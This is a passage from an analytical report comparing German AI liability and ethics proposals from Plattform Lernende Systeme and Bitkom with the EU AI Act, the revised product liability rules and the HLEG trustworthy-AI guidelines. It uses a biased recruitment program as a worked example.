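- critical infrastructure, such as energy, water and transport, and the essential services that depend on it.

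The maker of the recruitment program therefore could not use its terms of sale to leave all responsibility with the employer.

Companies cannot shift all responsibility to consumers. Regulators would decide each case partly by whether consumers know that a system is making a decision and can avoid it. When criticality is high, such as when a system's decisions could harm someone's mental or physical health, the paper suggests that lawmakers consider restricting freedom of contract and leaving responsibility with the manufacturer. Asking lawmakers only to consider this is surprisingly cautious when people could be injured. Users would still be responsible for gross negligence and criminal behaviour, and log files could help show who made a mistake.

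Plattform Lernende Systeme gives the example of a smart fridge that learns what a household consumes and orders more food in time. The owner would have to permit this explicitly, ideally with a limit on quantity or price, or else approve each order. This settles consent, but it doesn't always settle who pays. If the fridge orders ten litres of milk just before the family goes on holiday, and this is within the limit, the owner has presumably agreed to pay. If the fridge exceeds the limit, the manufacturer seems the obvious party to pay. Plattform Lernende Systeme does not discuss either case.

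Public bodies bear full responsibility under public law for harmful or unjustifiably discriminatory results for citizens or companies. They must also be able to explain their AI-supported decisions at any time. Plattform Lernende Systeme's reason is that the state has to justify itself to the population. Because the public body is fully responsible, a citizen who wrongly loses a benefit also does not have to work out whether the software or the clerk was at fault.

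### Bitkom's case for the existing law

In *Haftung für Künstliche Intelligenz (KI)* (September 2020), Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom, had argued that no new liability rules were necessary. It found no gaps in existing law, which it said already covered damage from technical devices. It particularly opposed strict liability (liability without fault) combined with compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI. It argued that road traffic and aviation law already dealt with the risks of self-driving cars and drones.

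Bitkom's main principle was that the law should be neutral between technologies. The keeper of a car is liable whether it runs on diesel, petrol or electricity, and similarly, liability should depend on how dangerous a device is, not on whether it contains AI. The criticality paper by Heesen and colleagues comes close to this position, because it also grades uses rather than technologies. The disagreement is over whether AI makes it so much harder to foresee harm and trace its cause that the old rules leave gaps.

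Bitkom thought not, because AI systems mostly assisted people, who could correct errors before they did damage. It expected this to remain so in the medium term. Given the evidence on automation bias, the argument relies too much on human checks. The forecast also now looks mistaken, since by September 2026 the platform itself was publishing advice on AI agents in companies.

Bitkom, which represents companies whose costs would rise under stricter liability rules, also warned that such rules would slow the spread of AI. In its survey of 503 companies with at least 50 employees, 9.4 per cent used AI in 2020 and 64 per cent were not considering it. The survey does not show that fear of liability was the reason so few companies used AI.

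### The AI Act's list and its delay

Lawmakers kept the Commission's four risk levels. The European Commission's page *AI Act* lists nine banned practices at the top level, including social scoring. The ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, has applied only since 2 December 2026. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams, rating people's credit and controlling safety functions in transport or robot-assisted surgery. Limited-risk systems must meet transparency duties, and minimal-risk systems face no special requirements.

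For high-risk systems, the EU therefore chose a list over the individual assessment favoured in the platform's papers. A list tells a company fairly quickly whether it has to comply and makes two authorities less likely to disagree, but it is less precise. It includes both a program that sorts twenty job applications for a bakery and one that screens a hundred thousand for a large corporation, although the criticality paper would distinguish them by spread.

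The Act's list also takes some account of context, because it names uses. The Act as passed in 2024 lets providers show that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But the list doesn't cover a dangerous new use until lawmakers or the Commission add it.

The duties for high-risk systems, including those on transparency and human oversight, do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for listed uses such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028.

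One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest. Heesen and colleagues had described a similar problem, that it is easier to agree that a use is risky than to specify what would make it safe.

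Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, doubts that more time will help. She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and thinks the changes are largely cosmetic and only postpone them. If she is right, companies will face much the same burden in 2027.

### New rules for defective software

Liability law is changing sooner. The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024, and the Bundestag passed a law to implement it in October 2026. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, on the news site ifun.de, that the German rules take effect on 9 December 2026 and are the first comprehensive overhaul of the country's product liability law since 1989.

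The new law treats software as a product however the customer obtains it, so it covers apps, cloud services and AI systems. It takes into account that manufacturers can still influence their products after the sale through updates. Courts can order companies to disclose relevant information, and new rules on the burden of proof help people who cannot tell which error caused the damage. Under certain conditions, claimants can also seek compensation from importers, suppliers or online platforms, which matters if the manufacturer is outside the EU. Open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a business.

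For consumers, product liability law is stricter than the responsibility chains, because manufacturers cannot exclude their liability by contract. The criticality paper only suggested considering such a rule at high criticality. But the law covers only injury, damage to property and damage to privately used data. If a faulty update switches off a smart fridge and the food spoils, the owner can probably claim for the food under this law. If the fridge orders ten litres of unwanted milk, contract law applies instead.

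The March 2026 draft applied only to products that companies place on the market from 9 December, according to PwC Deutschland's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026), so older products may stay under the old rules. Nicolas expects that courts will have to clarify when a software error justifies compensation.

The industry federation BDI (2026) says that the reform upsets a balanced system at industry's expense and invites abusive lawsuits. It wants courts to interpret the new rules narrowly and protect trade secrets better. Its concern about secrets is reasonable, since disclosure could reveal how a company's product works, but without disclosure a claimant often could not prove that the software was defective.

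Bitkom got part of what it wanted. The new rules apply to software in general, which fits its principle of neutrality, and the EU has no separate liability law for AI. But lawmakers rejected Bitkom's view that the existing law was sufficient.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault, for example against a company that had used an AI system carelessly. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the company's fault had led to the system's result. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025, and a course outline by the Deutsches Anwaltsinstitut, which trains lawyers, now lists its cancellation as a topic.

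The loss matters most to people whom the product liability law does not help. If a recruitment program rejects an applicant because she is a woman, it has not injured her or damaged her property or data. She can still sue the employer under anti-discrimination law, and data protection law may entitle her to an explanation, but she will not have the additional help with evidence that the directive could have given her.

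## Comparison with the EU High-Level Expert Group's guidelines

Voluntary ethical guidelines preceded the AI Act. In June 2018, almost three years before it proposed the Act, the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG) and asked its 52 members for guidelines that people who build and use AI could apply in their work. The group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. The Ethics Briefing, which Heesen and her co-authors wrote the following year, used the HLEG guidelines as one of its models.

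The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises the expert group's guidelines, which define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and in its social setting. They contain four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that people can find out what a system does and why. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) explains that the group drew these principles from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and from human rights law. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer at KU Leuven, coordinated the group, so she knows its work well but is not a neutral source.

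The group derived seven requirements from the principles and turned them into a list of questions for organisations to ask themselves. It could not test the list in the nine months it had, so organisations tried it out in the second half of 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The group then shortened the list, removed overlaps, separated legal obligations from recommendations, and published the result as ALTAI in July 2020. By comparison, the platform had checked its Ethics Briefing with only three companies, all of them members.

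### Seven requirements and three values

| HLEG requirement | Place in the Ethics Briefing | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Self-determination | The HLEG names three forms of oversight; the briefing requires a final human decision |
| Technical robustness and safety | Basic assumption | The HLEG adds fallback plans, accuracy and reproducibility |
| Privacy and data governance | A value of its own | The briefing adds anonymity in public and the integrity of personal identity |
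| Transparency | Self-determination, and a precondition of privacy | The HLEG includes business models; the briefing wants results translated into everyday terms |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Justice | The HLEG explicitly requires access for people with disabilities |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Split between the common good and sustainability | The HLEG includes other living beings |
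| Accountability | Justice | The HLEG stresses audits; the briefing stresses who is liable |

The two texts share most of their content but arrange it differently, which sometimes matters. The Ethics Briefing makes privacy a value of its own, which gives people grounds for complaint even if they have suffered no other harm. If a voice assistant records a conversation without being asked, the Ethics Briefing considers this a violation, whether the company intended it or the device malfunctioned. German law probably influenced this emphasis, since the country's constitutional court recognised a right to control one's own data in 1983.

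The Ethics Briefing is weaker on the environment. It reasonably treats sustainability as justice towards future generations, but its lists of measures include nothing on energy use or pollution. ALTAI at least includes a question about whether a system could harm the environment.

### Borrowed measures and new ones

The Ethics Briefing credits the HLEG with several of its practical measures, including procedures for safely aborting a process, channels for complaints about discrimination, ways to detect and respond to harm, and working arrangements that prevent staff from relying too much on a system.

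ALTAI asks an organisation whether it has provided a stop button or a safe way to abort an operation. The Ethics Briefing by Heesen and her co-authors also assigns each measure to developers, providers or users, so a company that buys its software can see what to demand from the supplier and what to organise itself.

The HLEG wrote for "AI practitioners", a term that excludes consumers and other end users. The Ethics Briefing also gives tasks to the people a system affects, although some of them, such as job applicants, can hardly carry out all of these tasks.

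The concern with market power is a more useful addition. Besides open interfaces and stricter competition law, Heesen and her co-authors suggest that governments fund start-ups and help small businesses build their own digital platforms. They also want lawmakers to make it possible to insure against damage caused by AI. None of the HLEG's seven requirements deals with monopolies. However, the group wrote separate recommendations for governments in June 2019, so its guidelines represent only part of its work.

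The HLEG offers a better vocabulary for human control. With a "human in the loop", a person can intervene in every decision. With a "human on the loop", people monitor the system as it runs and step in when necessary. A "human in command" decides whether and when to use the system. The Ethics Briefing's idea of a final human decision is close to "human in the loop", but "human on the loop" suits a driverless car better.

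The HLEG also gives companies a self-assessment tool, ALTAI, whose online version turns their answers into a diagram of strengths and weaknesses, with recommendations. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, found that it does not show how much each answer counts. ALTAI advises companies to begin with a fundamental rights impact assessment, which checks a system against the EU Charter, but a company that skips this step does not get a noticeably worse result. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, which discusses AI in hospitals, counts 63 questions in ALTAI and warns that answering yes or no is not enough. A good answer can require knowledge of both fundamental rights and cybersecurity, which a small company may not have.

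### When values conflict

Several people who commented on the HLEG's draft asked what to do when its principles conflict, so the group added a section on trade-offs. Organisations should give reasons for a trade-off, document it and keep it under review. Some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and nobody may balance them against other interests. If no trade-off is ethically acceptable, the guidelines state that work on the system "should not proceed in that form".

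The Ethics Briefing has no such procedure, but it comes close to setting a fixed limit in one case. It describes facial recognition combined with social scoring, in which a state rewards or punishes people for their behaviour, as incompatible with the right to privacy. The HLEG listed the scoring of citizens only as a "critical concern".

The HLEG's approach is better because it leaves a record that others can criticise and allows for abandoning the system. But the company that wants to sell the system also judges whether the trade-off is acceptable. *Vertrauenswürdige KI und verwandte Konzepte verstehen und anwenden*, a Fraunhofer white paper for businesses by Wulf, Fischer-Pressler and colleagues, also leaves the decision with the company. It points out that the larger datasets that fairness may require conflict with data protection and consume more energy and water.

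### The recruitment software in both texts

The Ethics Briefing describes recruitment software that learned from ten years of mostly male hires to rate women lower. Its developer can either remove the discriminatory variables or use representative data.

Removing the gender variable may not work. Amazon tested a very similar program, also trained on ten years of its own hiring data. Wulf and colleagues report that it still disadvantaged women after the company removed gender from the model. Other details in an application, such as membership of a women's sports club, can reveal the applicant's gender. Representative data help only if past decisions were fair. If managers underrated the women who applied, a dataset with more women will still contain those judgements.

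The developer should also put together a diverse team and make fairness a goal alongside efficiency. This is sound advice, but it does not include a way to measure fairness. The advice to the employer is harder to follow. The Ethics Briefing tells users to avoid AI where the risk of discrimination is high, which surely includes recruitment, so the employer should apparently stop using the program. Yet the next measure is to spot-check the program's recommendations, which makes sense only if the employer keeps using it.

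Under the HLEG guidelines, the company would first assess whether the program threatens fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. It would then use ALTAI to check whether it has a strategy against unfair bias in the data and the design of the algorithm. *Independent Ethical Assessment of Text Classification Models* (2021) quotes ALTAI's definition of bias, which covers systematic, repeatable errors that produce unfair outcomes. Because this definition concerns outcomes, removing the gender variable would not be enough if the program still rated women lower than equally good men.

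But the company still has to decide what counts as unfair. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply, and the program picks 80 of them for interviews. If men and women should have the same chance, it should invite 64 men and 16 women. But suppose only 240 of the men and 80 of the women are qualified. If qualified men and qualified women should have the same chance, and no one else should be invited, it should invite 60 men and 20 women. ALTAI asks companies whether they have considered different definitions of fairness, but neither text says which one to choose.

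The case also shows a weakness in the rule that a human must make the final decision. Because the program only sorts the applications, a person can make every hiring decision without noticing the bias. Spot checks may not reveal it either, because a single woman's low score can look plausible. Someone who monitored the program by comparing men's and women's scores over several months would be more likely to notice it.

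*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework organised around ALTAI's requirements, includes this kind of monitoring. Under the framework, organisations should check a system's outputs for bias that emerges over time, correct the data or their own practices when they find it, and let users challenge unfair results. The framework also indicates that ALTAI was still in use six years after its publication.

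Monitoring requires data about the applicants. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) notes that engineers who discover bias in recruitment software need a valid exception under the GDPR to use sensitive personal data to correct it. The GDPR specially protects data on ethnic origin and health but not gender, so checking for racism or discrimination against disabled people is legally harder than checking for sexism.

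Both texts also leave open whether the company owes money, a new interview or something else to the women it has already rejected. The Ethics Briefing calls for appropriate compensation and mentions an applicant rejected because of gender, while the HLEG requires accessible redress. The company may also be unable to work out who would have got the job.

### Vague, unenforceable and shaped by industry?

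Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher from Mainz and a member of the HLEG, criticised its guidelines as soon as they appeared. In the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, he called them lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague. He had worked on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons. He reported that the group had softened these into "critical concerns", and he blamed the influence of industry. Wulf and colleagues count 24 members from business, 17 from academia, 5 from civil society and 6 others.

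Smuha replies that the group adopted the guidelines by consensus, so no faction could impose its views. Members could write a dissenting opinion, but none did, and all signed. She adds that on the most disputed questions, such as the risks of machines with general, human-like intelligence, opinions often did not divide between industry, academia and civil society.

This does not fully answer Metzinger's complaint, which was about what the group had taken out. A consensus rule makes it hard for industry to add something to a text but easier to keep something out. The signatures are also weak evidence of agreement because, according to a note on the first page, members do not necessarily support every sentence.

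Smuha has a better answer to the charge of "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to avoid binding law. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, and an expert group cannot make law. In later recommendations, the group urged the EU to consider compulsory traceability, audits and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. The Commission proposed the AI Act less than two years later, so the guidelines evidently did not prevent regulation.

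The EU guidelines, however, had few means of enforcement. Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) noted that companies could ignore parts of ALTAI as they saw fit and that no certification scheme existed. The Ethics Briefing is no more binding than the EU guidelines.

Wulf and colleagues think the guidelines are vague because they have to suit everything from online advertising to self-driving cars. Companies learn that they should be transparent, but not how to tell whether they are transparent enough. The same is true of much of the Ethics Briefing, which specifies who should act more precisely than how much they should do. Wulf and colleagues also complain that the HLEG's concept lacks participation. That seems overstated, because their own summary of the seven requirements includes involving everyone with a stake in a system.

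In *Trustworthy AI: AI made in Germany and Europe?* (2023), the sociologists Hartmut Hirsch-Kreinsen and Thorben Krokowski treat trustworthy AI as a promise made by innovation policy and question more broadly whether it amounts to a separate German or European path. Their question applies to both bodies. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence advertises "responsible competitiveness" in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, and the platform wants Germany to become a leading supplier of trustworthy AI. These aims give both bodies a reason to avoid rules that would slow the industry down.

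The Ethics Briefing itself gives this suspicion only limited support. Four academics wrote it, and it calls for stronger competition law and compulsory certification of data protection in risky applications. Large technology companies would be unlikely to make these their priorities.

### From guidelines to law

The HLEG influenced the AI Act. The Act's preamble names the group and lists its seven requirements, and Wulf and colleagues describe the HLEG's concept as the basis of the law. For high-risk systems, the Act makes human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency mandatory. It covers discrimination partly through checks for bias in the data, and accountability through documentation and record-keeping. It leaves environmental protection largely to voluntary codes of conduct.

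The Act also puts some of Metzinger's red lines into law. It bans social scoring, but it does not cover autonomous weapons because it does not apply to military systems.

The Act goes further than either set of guidelines on the recruitment software. The provider must examine the training data for bias and act on what it finds. The provider may use specially protected data for this purpose under strict conditions. The employer must have competent people oversee the system and must tell applicants that it is being used, so the woman who applied would at least know about it. But these duties will not apply until December 2027, more than eight years after the HLEG published its guidelines.

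The platform's influence on the Act is much harder to trace. The clearest links run in the opposite direction, since the Ethics Briefing cites the HLEG and the criticality paper responds to the Commission's draft. In 2021, the criticality paper proposed controllability as an additional criterion. The final Act includes a similar new criterion for adding uses to the high-risk list, which considers how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it. But human override was also a theme of the HLEG guidelines, so the resemblance does not show that lawmakers took the idea from the platform. Influence on German policy is more plausible because the research minister jointly chairs the platform's steering committee, but this role is not evidence that a particular paper changed a law.
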